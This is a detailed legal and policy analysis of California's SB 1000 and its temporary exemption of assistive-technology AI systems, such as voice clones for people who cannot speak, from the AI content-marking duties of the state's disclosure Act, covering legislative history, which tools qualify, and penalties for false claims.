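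Suppose a man with ALS uses an app that speaks in his cloned voice, and he wants to record a birthday message for his daughter. If the app had a button for saving audio as a file, it would have failed the condition, because leaving out the button is clearly feasible. The exemption applied to whole products, so the company would have had to either remove the button or mark everything the app generated, including what he says at dinner.

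He could still have played the message aloud and recorded it on a second phone. An app maker can't prevent that, so the company would have kept its exemption. The daughter would have received a lower-quality recording with no mark in it. A fraudster could have done the same, so the condition would have made unmarked files less convenient to produce, but not impossible.

The word "stored" was also awkward. An app might keep the audio of a phrase its user says every day so it can play the phrase without delay, which is literally storage. The words "otherwise appropriated" suggest that the drafters were more worried about other people taking the audio. If so, a copy kept inside the app would have been harmless, but the text did not settle the question.

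The condition targeted exported files, where the case for marking is strongest. But it would have stopped disabled people from saving recordings of their messages, which anyone with a natural voice and a phone can do. A rule requiring marks only in exported files would have addressed the same risk and let them keep their recordings. No version of SB 1000 included such a rule. Under the final Act, the man and anyone else who uses the app can save a message and send it unmarked until 2029.

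In one respect, the February wording was better for small companies, because it exempted a "product, service, or application", whereas the Act exempts a "GenAI system". An app that sends typed sentences to another company's voice model is clearly a product, but it may not itself be a GenAI system.

### Who suggested the February wording?

How the exemption got into the bill is unknown. The legislative analyses list Becker as the bill's source, with no outside sponsor. In April, the Senate privacy committee called the bill "a product of many stakeholder conversations" but did not link any of them to accessibility. Disability Rights California's letter came four months after the February text, and the analyses record no earlier request from the group or anyone else.

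It is also unclear why Becker deleted the provision on 26 March. The Senate committee's analysis does not mention the deletion, but this means little because such analyses compare a bill with existing law, and the February exemption had never been law. Becker's later worry about abuse could explain the deletion, as could the no-download condition, which would have made the exemption nearly useless to many of the people it was for.

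The March version kept the wider definition of a covered provider, so for almost five months the bill would have imposed the full set of duties on a two-person company making a speech app. The Senate passed it in that form on 19 May, by 33 votes to 1.

### Becker's first answer: a line in the mark

Disability Rights California asked for an exemption for audio tools, but Becker refused. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he was concerned that an outright exemption "could enable bad actors to avoid disclosure requirements". He chose instead to require every latent disclosure to state whether the system behind it was designed to primarily function as assistive technology.

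The organisation's letter and Becker's amendment are both dated 9 June. Drafting an amendment normally takes more than a few hours, so Becker had probably heard the objection before the letter arrived. Because the dates match, it is also unclear which version the organisation was criticising when it referred to the bill "as currently drafted". If it meant the March text, the letter gives no opinion on the new item.

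The item only half answered the letter, because it eased the worry about authorship but made disclosure of a disability more likely. It had the advantage for Becker that nobody could use it to escape marking.

It also created work for companies that don't make assistive technology. The item applies to all covered providers, so the maker of a general image generator must state in its marks that its system is not assistive. The June version would have required this from the day the bill was signed. The Assembly committee suggested that Becker might delay the requirement "to give existing latent disclosure technologies time to adjust accordingly".

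The committee proposed to postpone only the new item, so its suggestion was not the origin of the exemption. If Becker had done only that, makers of speech apps would have started marking their audio in September 2026 with the ordinary AI mark, which would not have distinguished a patient's message from any other synthetic voice. Disability Rights California had objected to exactly that.

### The amendment of 21 August

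The bill passed the Assembly's privacy committee by 15 votes to 0 and its appropriations committee by 10 to 0, and from 2 July it was awaiting a vote of the full Assembly. The Act became operative on 2 August. On 21 August the Assembly amended the bill on the floor to postpone the assistive item to 1 January 2029, exempt assistive systems from the whole Act until then, and ban providers from falsely claiming that a system is assistive, with a penalty ten times the ordinary one.

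None of the published analyses explains why Becker accepted in August what he had refused in June, but the dates suggest a reason. If the marks could not carry the assistive item until 2029, marking assistive speech before then would have done the harm the advocates described without the remedy Becker had offered them. An exemption for the same period avoids this. The ban on false claims addresses his objection about bad actors, and its special penalty also expires on 1 January 2029. On this reading, he postponed his June position rather than abandoning it, since assistive systems must eventually carry marks. The reason for choosing 2029, rather than 2028 or 2030, is unknown.

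The phrase "designed to primarily function as assistive technology" entered the bill in June as something for a provider to state about its own system. Doubt about whether a system fit the phrase would have mattered fairly little then, because the provider had to mark its output either way. The August amendment made the phrase the test for whether the Act applies at all. The test may be so short because the phrase was written for the earlier purpose.

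No committee held a hearing on the exemption. The Assembly passed the bill four days after the amendment, and the Senate agreed to the changes two days later. The official summaries gave the exemption little prominence. The Assembly's floor analysis began with the bill's new procedure for licensees who break the rules. The Senate's list of the Assembly's main amendments included the assistive item and the ban on false representations, but grouped the exemption under "other changes". Legislators could still have found the exemption in the Legislative Counsel's digest at the top of the bill.

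### The votes

The Assembly passed SB 1000 by 72 votes to 0 on 25 August, with seven members not voting. The Senate approved the amended bill by 40 to 0 on 27 August. (One entry in the bill's history gives the Senate vote as 39 to 0, but the entry that cites a page of the Senate's journal gives 40 to 0.) Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority the bill needed as an urgency measure.

All 40 senators voted for the final bill, including the two who had opposed earlier versions, Brian Jones in committee and Steven Choi on the floor. Neither had previously voted on a text that mentioned assistive technology, and the analyses don't record their reasons. The closest thing to a contested vote in August was a procedural one on the day of the amendment, when the Assembly suspended one of its own rules by 55 votes to 17. Legislators never voted on the exemption separately, so the unanimous votes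 show that it was no obstacle to the bill, but not whether everyone had considered it.

Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. His office's announcement of that day's AI laws, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), described the bill as strengthening the Act to address evolving technology. That description did not mention assistive tools.

### What industry asked for

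Companies had objected to the Act from the beginning, but on grounds other than accessibility. TechNet, a technology trade association, and three other business groups opposed the original bill in an April 2024 letter, *SB 942 (Wicks)* (2024). They argued that watermarks were easy to break or fake, that no program could watermark text, and that federal standards would be better than state ones. That August, after lawmakers amended the bill and delayed its start date, TechNet announced in *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) that it and its allies were now neutral.

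By June 2026 TechNet's position on SB 1000 was "support if amended", as was Disability Rights California's. TechNet welcomed the end of the duty to offer users a visible label, a requirement it called unfeasible. Its emphasis had changed since 2024, when it wanted disclosure to consumers first and watermarking later, once the technology had matured. The Assembly committee quoted three further requests from TechNet, none of which concerned disability.

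TechNet wanted an exemption for business customers, so that a provider would not be liable for content that its customers' users generate, but the final Act has none. Such an exemption might have incidentally helped AAC users, because it could have freed a general voice company that supplies an assistive app from the marking duty.

The association also thought the limits on data from verification tools were too strict for companies that need operational data to maintain and improve the tools. The August amendment did not change those limits.

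TechNet had more success with its third request, that licensees be directly responsible for complying instead of developers having to police them. The June text required a developer to end the access of a licensee who broke the marking, but the August text lets the developer send a notice instead.

Other companies had pressed for the same change. In June, GitHub, which hosts software projects, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in arguing that open source licences are meant to be irrevocable, so a law that forces developers to revoke them could not work. They proposed requiring developers only to notify users of good practice in their documentation, as the European Union's code does. Kühn (2026) replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that the companies had misdescribed how free software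 licences work, and that the AI systems at issue were not free software.

WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and verify audiovisual evidence, sided with the Conservancy. In a letter to Becker on 17 August, it asked the Legislature to keep mandatory termination because a developer has no other way to stop a licensee who removes the marks. It also wanted systems to add a new mark, linked to the old one, whenever a crop or format conversion broke the original. Four days later the Assembly made termination optional and did not add the new-mark requirement. WITNESS had warned that marking only some AI content would teach the public not to rely on marks. It was writing about licensees, but the same argument applies to the exemption, which appeared that week, too late for the letter to address.

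At the committee hearing on 16 June, a lobbyist for Google and Adobe said he hoped the bill would become law before the original Act took effect and caused confusion, according to the CalMatters transcript. Becker told the committee that he had worked with industry, civil society and officials abroad, including in the European Union. He mentioned the entertainment industry in particular, and said he was confident that the Act's existing exemptions would prevent unintended harm to creators and studios. The August amendment then narrowed those exemptions to video games only, and the analyses don't explain this reversal either.

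*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an engineer's commentary on the June text, warned that anyone who published a modified image model online, including small developers, would have every duty in the Act, and that websites might respond by blocking models instead of checking each one. A volunteer who adapts an open voice model for people who cannot speak would have been in the same position, though the commentary did not discuss accessibility. The analyses list no position from any maker of speech devices or AAC apps. Those companies perhaps had the most to gain from the exemption, and they may have lobbied in private or not known about the bill.

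### Where the parties ended up

Disability Rights California's last known position is "support if amended", from June. The Senate's floor analysis lists no opponents and three supporters as of 25 August: the Center for AI and Digital Policy, ForensicVB and Transparency Coalition.ai. CalMatters' longer list of supporters also omits Disability Rights California. The August exemption was broader than the one the organisation had requested but only temporary, so it may not have considered its condition met.

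TechNet's final position is also uncertain, because CalMatters counts it as a supporter but the Senate's list does not. CalMatters also counts the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill only on condition of amendments, so it may count conditional support as support.

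## Which accessibility tools are exempt?

Voice software built for people who cannot speak is probably exempt until 2029, but a general voice generator probably isn't, no matter who uses it. Captions, written image descriptions and several other accessibility tools don't need the exemption because the marking duty doesn't apply to them. No court or agency appears to have ruled on any of these products, so the answers below apply the Act's wording to the makers' descriptions of their tools.

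### Five questions, in order

The question of whether a tool is assistive comes last, since a tool outside the marking duty has nothing to be exempt from.

1. Is the tool a GenAI system? In the final text that CalMatters published, AI is a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and a GenAI system must also generate synthetic content that emulates its training data. A modern synthetic voice that has learned from recordings fits. An older synthesiser that calculates sounds from fixed rules has no training data to emulate, so it probably doesn't.
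2. Is it publicly accessible in California? The Act doesn't define the phrase. An app or device that any Californian can buy presumably meets it, even if the software runs without an internet connection.
3. Does it output images, video or audio? The marking duty doesn't cover text.
4. Does it create that content, or alter it by more than a minor modification?
5. Is it designed to primarily function as assistive technology?

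If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the provider doesn't have to mark the output. The table lists the likely results.

| Tool | Result until 2029 | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Voice clone made for a dedicated speech device | Likely exempt | Its makers built it to replace lost speech |
| Voice clone feature built into a phone | Likely exempt | The feature is assistive, though the phone isn't |
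| General voice platform used by someone who cannot speak | Likely not exempt | Its makers designed it for many purposes |
| AAC app that speaks through a general platform | Likely not exempt, as to the audio | The platform's system generates the voice |
| Software that turns impaired speech into clear speech | Likely exempt | Same as for a voice clone, if this is its main purpose |
| Screen reader voice | Unclear | The same voice may serve other features |
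| Image description | Not covered anyway | Text |
| Captions | Not covered anyway | Text |
| Sign language avatar | Likely exempt | Its main audience is deaf people |
| Synthetic audio description | Unclear | Depends on which voice software the producer uses |
| Noise removal in hearing devices | Not covered anyway | Minor modification |
| Experimental brain implant that produces speech | Not covered anyway | Not publicly accessible |

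### Tools outside the marking duty

Apple's Generated Subtitles use on-device speech recognition to display a transcript of videos that have no captions. The output is text, and viewers can change its appearance in the playback menu, so it apparently stays separate from the picture.

An app that exports a new copy of the video with captions drawn into the picture is a harder case. Its output is a video, and adding captions isn't on the Act's list of minor modifications. The maker seems to have a good argument that the AI wrote only the text and ordinary software put it on the screen. If that argument failed, the maker would have to show that the app was primarily assistive, which could be difficult because many people with good hearing like captions.

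Image description also produces text. Apple's Image Explorer describes photographs, scanned bills and other images on the screen for blind people and people with low vision, who can also point the camera at something and ask questions about it. The feature uses Apple Intelligence, Apple's brand for a range of AI functions, many of them unrelated to disability. That would be a problem at the fifth question, but the tool's text output settles the matter before then. If the phone then reads the description aloud, the voice is a separate output.

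Text-only tools therefore need no exemption from marking, but two of the Act's other rules could still apply to them. Every covered provider must offer a disclosure verification tool, with no exception for a provider whose system produces only text. A court would be unlikely to insist on one in that case, because the tool would check images, video and audio for signs that they came from a system that can't make any of them. The limit on how much personal information a provider can demand for access to its system also doesn't depend on the type of output, so a text-only tool that describes images might have to follow it unless the tool qualified as assistive.

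Hearing devices that only suppress background noise are ruled out at the fourth question, because the list of minor modifications includes "denoising and removal of background noise in audio." Most hearing devices do more than that. For example, Apple's hearing aid feature for AirPods Pro also lets people with mild to moderate hearing loss adjust amplification, balance and tone. The list covers changes to a picture's brightness and contrast but not to a sound's loudness. The omission probably doesn't matter, since software that only makes existing sounds louder isn't generating synthetic content.

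A device that used a generative model to rebuild a muffled voice would be harder to classify. Its maker would probably need the exemption, and could claim it more easily for a hearing aid than for earphones that people mostly use for music.

Experimental brain implants that produce speech, such as those in *A Lost Voice Regained*, fail the second question for now because the public can't get them. Their output is clearly audio and their purpose assistive, so the exemption would very likely apply if a company put one on sale in California before 2029.

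### Voices built for people who cannot speak

The clearest candidate for the exemption is a voice clone made for a dedicated speech device. Tobii Dynavox sells such devices, and its subsidiary Acapela Group makes a voice cloning service called My-Own-Voice. Tobii Dynavox's course description, *my-own-voice*, presents the service as a way to re-create voices that people would otherwise lose to disease, and reports more than 5,000 users a year. That would have been far below the old Act's threshold of a million users a month.

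To create a voice, the user records 50 short phrases, according to *Acapela My-Own-Voice now included at no additional cost with qualifying TD Devices* (2026), an announcement on Tobii Dynavox's British website. The finished voice is stored on the device and works offline. A child who has never been able to speak can use a voice recorded by a sibling or parent. The case for the exemption is just as strong then, because the clone still lets the child do something that a disability prevents.

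Acapela is a general text-to-speech company, and My-Own-Voice may share technology with its ordinary commercial voices. A government lawyer could argue that this shared technology, rather than My-Own-Voice, is the system that must qualify for the exemption. But My-Own-Voice has its own recording process and an openly assistive purpose, so the exemption probably still applies.

These devices offer voices other than My-Own-Voice. Tobii Dynavox's *Discover a voice that feels like you* (2026) advertises more than 350 AI voices from Acapela and Microsoft, and support for voice clones from ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices for many purposes. If Microsoft and ElevenLabs supply these voices from their general systems, the exemption probably doesn't cover them. A user could then choose a different voice in the settings and switch from unmarked to marked speech without knowing it.

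Apple's Personal Voice, built into its phones, tablets and computers, clones the user's voice. Apple says it is for people who are at risk of losing their voice or have a condition that can progressively affect it. They read ten phrases aloud, or a set of three-word phrases if full sentences are too hard, and the device builds the voice in under a minute. They can then type what they want to say and have Live Speech say it in that voice, or use the voice in an AAC app.

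An iPhone isn't designed primarily as assistive technology, but Personal Voice is, if the AI that generates the voice counts as a separate system. Two facts reported by 9to5Mac make this a little less certain. The improved version relies on Apple Intelligence, so it may share models with features for everybody. Users can also choose their Personal Voice for other functions, such as having the phone read text aloud. Still, those functions are also in the accessibility settings, and it seems fairly clear that Apple designed Personal Voice mainly as assistive technology, so it is likely exempt.

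Some software listens to people whose speech strangers have trouble understanding and repeats their sentences in a clearer synthetic voice. Because this replaces the speech itself, which goes well beyond removing noise, the provider would have to mark the result if the exemption didn't apply. The exemption should apply to a tool designed for people with speech disabilities, but probably not to a general voice changer that happens to work well for them. Software that only shows a written transcript is a text tool and needs no exemption.

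Disability Rights California's argument about human-authored speech is particularly strong here, since the user has said the words aloud. It is a little weaker for a product such as SpeakUnique, which, according to the reseller assistive.co.nz, makes personalised synthetic voices for communication aids, including for people whose speech is already impaired or unintelligible. Those voices speak what a user enters into the aid, and the aid may have helped to write it.

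### Signing avatars, audio description and screen readers

A sign language avatar is an animated figure that signs text or spoken announcements. It may not be a GenAI system if it plays back a human signer's recorded movements without using AI to combine them. But if a model trained on videos of signers generates the movements, the output is synthetic video, and the maker needs the exemption.

The maker of a signing avatar has a good claim to the exemption, because the tool gives deaf people access to information they would otherwise miss. This holds even if a railway company or a museum operates the avatar, since the definition of assistive technology doesn't require disabled people to operate the equipment themselves. But if a general video generator can also produce a signing figure on request, its provider must presumably mark that video like any other.

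Audio description is narration, placed between lines of dialogue, that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. One AI system might write the script (text), and another might read it in a synthetic voice (audio). The exemption probably applies if the producer uses software made for audio description, but probably doesn't if the producer pastes the script into a general voice generator, even though the viewer hears the same thing.

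There is less reason to leave this audio unmarked than there is for a voice clone. The narrator isn't a person whose authorship anyone could doubt, and a mark wouldn't reveal that any particular person is disabled. The exemption applies anyway, because its wording doesn't depend on whether a mark would do harm.

With screen readers, the difficulty is deciding whether the system is the whole screen reader or only its voice software. VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, tells blind people and people with low vision what is on the screen, either aloud or in braille. If the system is VoiceOver as a whole, it is almost certainly exempt, because everything about it points to an assistive design. But Apple lets people choose from the device's built-in voices, and the software that produces them may also read out messages or directions to other users. If that software is the system, it looks like a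 general one.

The result matters less for screen readers than for AAC. A screen reader's speech is usually heard only by its user, and the software rarely produces a file to share. But a provider can't ignore the question for that reason, because the marking duty begins when a system creates content, whether or not anyone shares it.

### When a general system becomes someone's voice

Jennifer Wexton, then a Democratic member of Congress from Virginia, has progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that left her unable to speak clearly. On 25 July 2024 she addressed the US House of Representatives through an AI clone of her earlier voice. It was believed to be the first speech on the House floor in a cloned voice, according to *A neurological disorder stole her voice*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

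ElevenLabs made the clone of Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice. *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice* (2024), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, says the company approached her office and her staff sent it more than an hour of recorded speeches and public appearances. The voice was ready within days. Wexton typed her words on an iPad, arranged them with a stylus and pressed play.

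She had tried an Apple program in late 2023, but the disease had affected her voice too much for Apple's AI to use it. The general system could work from recordings made before she became ill. Leibowitz describes the same advantage in *ElevenLabs Impact Program Innovates in Assistive Technology* for Sarah Ezekiel, a British artist diagnosed with motor neurone disease in 2000. Her children had been too young to remember how she sounded. According to ElevenLabs, eight seconds of audio from an old VHS tape were enough to recreate her voice.

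California's Act did not apply to Wexton's speech, which she gave in Washington two years before the Act took effect. But a California legislator who loses her ability to speak could use the same kind of voice generator to give a speech in 2027. The generator is a GenAI system, anyone in the state can sign up for it, and it creates new audio, so whether the Act applies depends on the fifth question.

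ElevenLabs describes itself as an AI audio research and deployment company that works on speech, sound effects and music. One of its two platforms runs voice agents for businesses, and the other "localizes content at scale, tells stories and improves accessibility". Because accessibility is only one of several purposes, the system is likely not exempt, and the company would have to mark the legislator's speech in the same way as an advertising voiceover.

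ElevenLabs could point to its Impact Program, which aims to provide a million voices to people with permanent speech loss. According to ElevenLabs' *Expanding access*, applicants create a free account, choose a nonprofit that supports people in their region with their diagnosis, and receive a five-year licence if approved. The programme changes the price and who pays it, but it doesn't seem to change the design of the system. The MND Association, a British charity, lists ElevenLabs as a voice banking service in its *Voice banking services comparison chart* (2025), but a charity's recommendation is better evidence of how people use a product than of what its makers designed it for.

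The more natural view is that the public system is the one that generates the audio, and the legislator's clone determines which voice it imitates. One could argue instead that the clone is a system in its own right, because somebody made it solely so that one disabled woman could speak. But Wexton's team let only three people use her clone, so as a separate system it would hardly be "publicly accessible". If each clone were a separate system, private clones would fall outside the Act altogether, including one that a fraudster made of somebody else's voice. A court would have good reason to reject that result.

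ElevenLabs might still qualify by building a separate system for AAC users, perhaps one tuned for quick replies in conversation and available only through speech devices. The Act doesn't specify how different this system would have to be from the company's existing one. Rebranding the same model shouldn't be enough, because the exemption depends on how the system is designed.

Some people would want the legislator's speech marked anyway. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that he found Wexton's case moving and fully supported it. He also wanted voice cloning companies to attach credentials showing how their audio was made, store everything their customers generate and know who those customers are. Wexton also thought the technology needed more safeguards, though the AP report doesn't include her view on marking her own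 speech.

### Does "system" mean the model, the app or the feature?

Several of these results depend on where a system begins and ends. The Act's wording gives clues in both directions.

Other provisions suggest that "system" means a model rather than a whole app. The definition of a GenAI system mentions "the system's training data", which is the data used to train a model. The rule for hosting sites applies to those that offer a system's "source code or model weights" (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). The video game exclusion, in the line above the assistive technology exemption, mentions products and applications, so the Legislature could have used those words if it had wanted to exempt whole assistive apps.

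However, a provider that sends users to someone else's verification tool must make that tool accessible "through the user interface of the covered provider's GenAI system". A model alone has no user interface, so "system" here seems to mean an app. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a Morgan Lewis law firm alert written about the Act before SB 1000, warned "service providers offering users GenAI functionalities", which also suggests that the Act covers more than model developers.

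The choice has practical consequences for AAC apps that use another company's voices. The table compares one of them with Personal Voice.

| If "system" means | Personal Voice | AAC app with an ElevenLabs voice |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Exempt if Apple designed the model mainly for this | ElevenLabs must mark the audio |
| The whole product | Not exempt if the product is the phone | The app is exempt, but ElevenLabs probably still has to mark |
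| The feature | Exempt | Depends on whether the voice feature belongs to the app or to ElevenLabs |

Predictable is a good example of such an app. Galvin writes in *Preserving identity at scale* that it is for people with conditions such as ALS, cerebral palsy, stroke and throat cancer. Her employer, Therapy Box, worked with ElevenLabs to add ElevenLabs voices to the app. Galvin calls the result "a personalized voice companion", which supports the view that the app and the voice form a single assistive product.

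The way users connect an AAC app to ElevenLabs supports the opposite view. Spoken's *Which AAC Apps Support ElevenLabs Voices?*, by the maker of another AAC app, found four apps that offered these voices in February 2026, including Predictable, Smartbox's Grid and its own. In all four, the user needs an ElevenLabs account and must give the app an API key, a code that lets one program use another company's service. The user is therefore a direct customer of ElevenLabs, and the app works more like a keyboard for a service they already have. Cboard (2025) has announced a similar partnership, but Spoken found that the integration worked only in the browser version.

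Therapy Box may not need the exemption for that audio, because passing sentences to ElevenLabs doesn't obviously make Therapy Box the producer of a GenAI system. Whether or not it needs the exemption, its users' speech is marked unless a court decides that the app, rather than ElevenLabs' service, created the audio.

The answer can vary within one app. Spoken's *New to Version 1.9.3* says that people who don't want an ElevenLabs account can use the device's own voices or their Apple Personal Voice. Someone could type "see you at six" with two different voices and get one clip with a mark and one without.

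Some apps also save audio to play later. Predictable can download a clip of every phrase on a user's board so that the ElevenLabs voice works offline, and Speech Assistant, the fourth app on Spoken's list, saves clips to its buttons. A mark has to include the date and time when the system created the content, so a clip created in March and played in June would carry the March date. That could mislead anyone using the mark to work out when a person said something.

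The most workable reading is probably to identify the AI that generates the sound or picture, along with whatever it needs to run, and then look at what its developer designed it for. This fits most of the Act's wording and stops a general voice company from avoiding its duties by supplying an assistive app. It also means small AAC companies can't give their users unmarked speech just by designing a good app. They need to find a voice supplier whose own system is exempt or adapt a model themselves.

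### Use, design and "primarily"

Whether a product meets the definition of assistive technology depends on how it is used, but whether it is exempt depends on what it was designed for. The two tests give the same result for most speech devices, but a product can meet one without meeting the other.

Unlike the voice generator the legislator uses as an assistive tool, Live Speech was designed for that purpose, but people without a speech disability can use it too. On an older page, Apple offers it to people who cannot speak or have a speech disability, and also to those who "prefer to communicate through text". A man who can speak could use it to join a phone call from a quiet library. If Live Speech with a Personal Voice is exempt, the audio it generates for him needs no mark.

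Reading "use" as "intended use" would combine the two tests. A system would then qualify if its developer designed it mainly for the uses in the definition. How customers use it would be evidence of the developer's intent but wouldn't decide whether it qualifies.

The Act doesn't specify whether "primarily" means the largest single purpose or more than half. If 40% of the design work on an app that reads articles aloud went into helping people with dyslexia, 35% into helping commuters and 25% into helping language learners, the app would be exempt under the first definition but not the second. Real developers don't divide their work so neatly. Predictable would meet either definition. Galvin mentions users who can still speak but need help when they are tired or overloaded, and autistic people who prefer writing, but nearly all the uses she describes are connected with a disability. ElevenLabs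 would probably meet neither definition.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded Senator Becker's fear that the exemption could be abused. That fear is a reason to base the exemption on a tool's design rather than its use. If the exemption depended on use, any customer of a general voice platform could claim to need it, and someone would have to verify the claim.

But Disability Rights California's complaint was about how a voice is used, since a listener can mistake a person for a machine whichever company made the voice. A test based on a tool's design leaves out people like Wexton and Ezekiel, who used a general-purpose system because they had only old recordings.

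A test based on use might also be easier to run than it looks. ElevenLabs already approves individual applicants for its free licences, with help from nonprofits that know the relevant conditions. The Legislature could have let providers leave the mark out for accounts approved this way. Applicants would have had to give a company health information, and anyone without a diagnosis would have been left out. But the test would have covered people who now get nothing from the exemption because the voice that suits them best comes from a general system.

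## Can a provider misuse the exemption to avoid labelling?

A provider can misuse the exemption, at least for a while, because no agency certifies assistive systems in advance. A company selling a general voice cloning service could call it assistive technology and stop marking its audio. Senator Becker had this risk in mind when he first refused an exemption. The final Act bans false claims, with a penalty of $50,000 a day, but the ban probably doesn't apply to a company that relies on the exemption without claiming anything.

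### How much voice clone fraud is there?

Official figures don't separate voice cloning from other uses of AI. The FBI (2026) counted 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. People aged 60 and over made one in seven of those complaints but suffered nearly 40% of the losses, $352 million. The table shows the categories in which the FBI describes a role for synthetic voices, but its sums cover every use of AI, including chatbots that write a fraudster's messages.

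| Fraud with a reported AI link | Losses in 2025 | How criminals can use a synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | Fake endorsements by celebrities and chief executives |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | A request for a wire payment in a cloned voice |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | A call from a "relative" in trouble |
| Employment | $13 million | A disguised voice in an online job interview |

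The fake calls from relatives, which the FBI calls "distress" scams, are the category closest to pure voice cloning. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them. The true figure is probably higher, because victims may never find out that the voice was cloned. The FBI similarly says that many victims of investment fraud, which caused over $8 billion in total losses, didn't realise how much AI was involved.

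The FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. That total is a poor measure of voice scams because it includes text messages about unpaid road tolls.

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked four companies that offer voice cloning (ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED) what they do to stop scammers from using their services, as Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reported. Her letters, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), describe scammers who use cloned voices to pose as banks, utilities, government agencies or romantic partners on dating apps.

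None of these figures measures how much fraud a mark would prevent. A mark would hardly help someone who answers a call from a fake grandson, because phone companies don't have to display it. It could help more against a fake celebrity endorsement on a large social network, because those networks will have to display it. So if a general voice company wrongly stopped marking its audio, it would mostly harm people who see or hear clips online. Determined criminals can also strip marks or use software that never adds them.

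### What does a false claim cost?

Section 22757.3(d), in the final text that CalMatters published, forbids a provider to "falsely represent" that its system meets the exemption's test. Section 22757.4.1 sets the penalty at $50,000 per violation and counts each day separately. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, as they can for the ordinary penalty. The amount is fixed, so the section does not expressly allow a judge to reduce it for a small company or a minor breach.

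Suppose a company runs a voice generator that its customers mostly use for advertisements. On 1 March 2027 it starts describing the generator on its website as assistive technology and switches off the marks. A city attorney sues over the first 30 days.

- False claims: 30 × $50,000 = $1,500,000
- Missing marks: 30 × $5,000 = $150,000
- Total: $1,650,000

The city attorney can seek both sums because the missing marks breach a different duty, which carries the ordinary penalty. If the company had also closed its free verification tool, the city attorney could try to add another $150,000. The company would argue that the penalty under the Act depends on the number of days in violation, not the number of duties breached each day.

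The company could also point to a drafting error. The daily count applies when a provider is "in violation of this section", meaning section 22757.4.1, but that section only sets the penalty, and the ban is in section 22757.3. If a court read the wording literally, the daily count would never start and the company might owe $50,000 once. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the sentence about daily violations with no effect.

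$1.5 million a month is far more than most general voice companies could save by not marking their audio. A business has more reason not to mark if its customers will pay extra for audio that nobody can trace. Such a business may be hard to sue, or may have little money left by the time a court orders it to pay.

### Can a provider stay silent?

The ban applies only to a provider that makes a representation, and the exemption doesn't require a provider to register, notify anyone or put a statement on its product. If the company in the example had switched off its marks without changing its website, it would have owed $150,000 for the 30 days instead of $1.65 million.

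A city attorney could argue that leaving out the mark is itself a claim to be exempt. That argument seems weak, because audio can lack a mark for many reasons, and a listener who finds none learns nothing about the system's design. The city attorney would have a better argument if the company told an investigator that its audio has no marks because the product is assistive. The Act doesn't specify who must hear a false representation, so a letter to the Attorney General might count as much as an advertisement.

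The ban also applies only to covered providers, meaning those who produce GenAI systems. A shop that resells someone else's voice generator as a disability aid may not count as producing one, in which case general advertising law would govern any false description by the shop.

Investigators may have trouble identifying providers that misuse the exemption. They can easily find advertisements, but an unmarked clip doesn't identify the company that made it. The Act requires the Attorney General to set up a way for providers to report licensees who break the rules, but not a way for people to report false claims that a product is assistive. Fraud victims and competitors can't sue for the Act's penalties.

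### What about an honest mistake?

A developer may sincerely but mistakenly believe that its product is primarily assistive. The Act doesn't specify whether such a mistake counts as a false representation.

On the strict reading, a statement is false if it is untrue, whether or not the provider knew that. Other parts of the Act support this reading because they mention knowledge explicitly. A provider must act against a licensee only if it "knows" of the breach, and a hosting site must not "knowingly" offer unmarked models. The Legislature could have written "knowingly" into the ban on false statements too, but did not.

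There are also arguments for requiring some fault. People often use "falsely represent" to mean deceiving someone, and a penalty ten times the ordinary one looks like a punishment for cheating. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a concern about "bad actors", a term that poorly describes a developer who misjudged an undefined word. Whether a product is "primarily" assistive is also partly a matter of opinion. The wording supports the strict reading, but a court would probably look hard for a way to require some fault before taking $1.5 million from a two-person company for a wrong guess.

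Until a court decides, the penalty could discourage honest developers, particularly those with borderline products such as an app that reads articles aloud to people with dyslexia and to commuters. Suppose the app's maker sees a 5% chance that the app doesn't qualify, and assumes that a lawsuit would follow if it doesn't. If the maker leaves out the marks and advertises the app as assistive, its expected penalty is 5% of $55,000, or $2,750 a day. If it leaves out the marks and makes no claim, the expected penalty is $250 a day. Both figures are too high because lawsuits are much less certain than that, but making the claim still carries the larger expected penalty.

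A developer that marks every audio clip could still owe $50,000 a day for wrongly calling its app assistive, because the ban applies to the claim itself. The safest course for a borderline product is to mark the audio and describe the app more narrowly, by what it does. "Helps people with dyslexia read," for example, can be true even if the app wasn't designed mainly for them.

This is an odd result for a provision meant to protect an accessibility exemption. Developers cannot get a ruling in advance and have no grace period to correct a mistake, although a licensee notified that its modified system breaks the rules has 96 hours to fix it. A similar period for a first false claim would have spared honest developers without helping a company that kept lying. Makers of dedicated speech devices face much less risk, because their design records, testing and customers would support the claim.

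### What if a user misuses an exempt tool?

The ban doesn't apply to users. Suppose a man uses his aunt's exempt speech app to clone his grandfather's voice from old voicemails, then sends his grandmother an unmarked voice message asking for money. The app's maker hasn't lied about its product, and the Act places no duty on the man.

Other laws cover harmful impersonation and fraud, whatever kind of software a person uses. California Penal Code section 528.5 makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online or by other electronic means, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to get money by deception over phone lines or the internet.

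Civil Code section 3344 lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their voice in advertising or on products without consent. This could help a celebrity whose voice is used in a fake endorsement, but it wouldn't help the grandfather here. SB 11, a bill on AI, would have amended section 3344 and added a chapter to the Penal Code, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB11* records that the veto stood in March 2026.

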